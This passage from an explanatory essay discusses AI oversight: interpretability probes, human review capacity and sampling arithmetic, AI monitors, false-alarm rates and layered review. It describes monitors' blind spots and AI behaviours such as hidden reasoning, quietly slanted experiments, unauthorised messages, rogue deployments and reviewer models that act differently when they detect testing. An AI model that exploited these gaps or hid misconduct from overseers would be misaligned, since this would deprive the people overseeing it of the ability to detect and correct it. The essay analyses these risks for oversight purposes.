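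Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations into readable text. Another Anthropic study found internal thoughts in Claude that didn't appear in its output. Such tools could show a committee something it would miss if it saw only a model's good behaviour and clean written reasoning.

For years, many interpretability researchers had the more ambitious goal of taking a model apart and explaining completely how it works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from that goal to solving practical safety problems.

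Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on safety applications that could be useful within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

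The decline in written reasoning is part of the motivation for these methods. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. His team also uses the methods to investigate incidents, where an explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

An unreliable monitor can still be a good alarm for unsanctioned growth. If a probe reacts to something harmless, staff lose half an hour. An occasional early warning is worth that time, provided false alarms don't become so common that people stop responding.

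A committee needs more from the same probes, because it may have to reject a model worth billions over a pattern that nobody can fully interpret. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4 despite such a pattern. A committee may be more tempted to make the opposite error and take a clean reading as proof of good aims, when the probes may have missed bad ones. The Anthropic team's caution is a good reason not to rely on a clean reading alone.

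### How much people can review

Somebody has to read what the monitors find. Suppose a person can review an agent's work ten times faster than the agent produces it, so that eight hours of agent work takes 48 minutes to check. OpenAI reported a rate of 3.1 agent-days for each human workday in August. At that rate, reviewing everything would take 31% of a person's workday, which is demanding but possible. At 30 agent-days, it would take three full-time reviewers for every person using agents.

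The result depends heavily on the speed of review:

Full-time reviewers needed = agent-days per human day / review speed

Skimming a report for obvious mistakes may well go ten times faster than writing it, but checking whether an agent has quietly slanted an experiment is slower. If careful review is only three times faster than the agent's work, reviewing 3.1 agent-days of work takes slightly more than the reviewer's whole day.

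Reviewers can read a sample instead. One person facing 30 agent-days of work can read a third of it at the faster speed. If misconduct leaves a single trace in that work, the reviewer has a one-in-three chance of reading it. If it leaves five traces scattered at random, the chance of reading at least one is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Sampling is therefore fairly good at finding persistent misconduct, such as weeks of unauthorised messages, but poor at finding one decisive change to a successor's training data. (This assumes that the reviewer recognises every trace, which is generous.)

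Actual samples can be far smaller. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. At that rate, how the company picks the 50 matters much more than how carefully people read them.

People are also losing some informal chances to notice trouble. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. This presumably saves time, but an experienced colleague who heard about a strange failure at office hours might have asked what else was going on.

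AI monitors can read everything. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that these monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of the agents the developer uses internally. They propose that outside evaluators check six claims about the monitors, including that they cover every internal use, would detect a rogue deployment, and are trustworthy.

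Coverage is the easiest to check, and gaps in it can be embarrassing. In July, the monitor that OpenAI believes would have given more than a day's warning wasn't running.

Detection is harder because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose an AI reviewer checks 100,000 sessions, of which 10 involve serious misconduct. It catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 1,000 sessions. People then have about 1,009 alarms to investigate, and fewer than 1% are real. A second, more careful AI reviewer with the same error rates on these alarms would flag about 8 of the real cases and 10 of the false ones. People could investigate those 18 alarms properly, but the second reviewer would miss about one more real case.

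This is a good argument for layers like OpenAI's, which follow the probes with an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. But as with repeated alignment tests, the calculation assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both are versions of the same model. And the second reviewer only removes false alarms; it doesn't catch what the first missed.

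The hardest claim to establish is that the reviewer can be trusted. A developer can use an older model, which people know better but which may not understand what a newer model is doing. Or it can use the newest model, which understands the work but may have the same flaw as the agent it is checking. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. This is a sensible way to measure whether a reviewer can recognise misconduct, but it is weaker evidence that the reviewer will always report it, because the reviewer might be able to tell when it is being tested.

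On the unsanctioned pathway, an untrustworthy AI reviewer fails to raise an alarm, but a hard limit might still hold. On the sanctioned pathway, the reviewer's reports become part of the evidence for the next approval. If a committee misjudges a third-generation model and then uses it to check the fourth, the original mistake affects both the new model and the evidence about it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review can be a useful second opinion, as long as people could defend the assessment without it.
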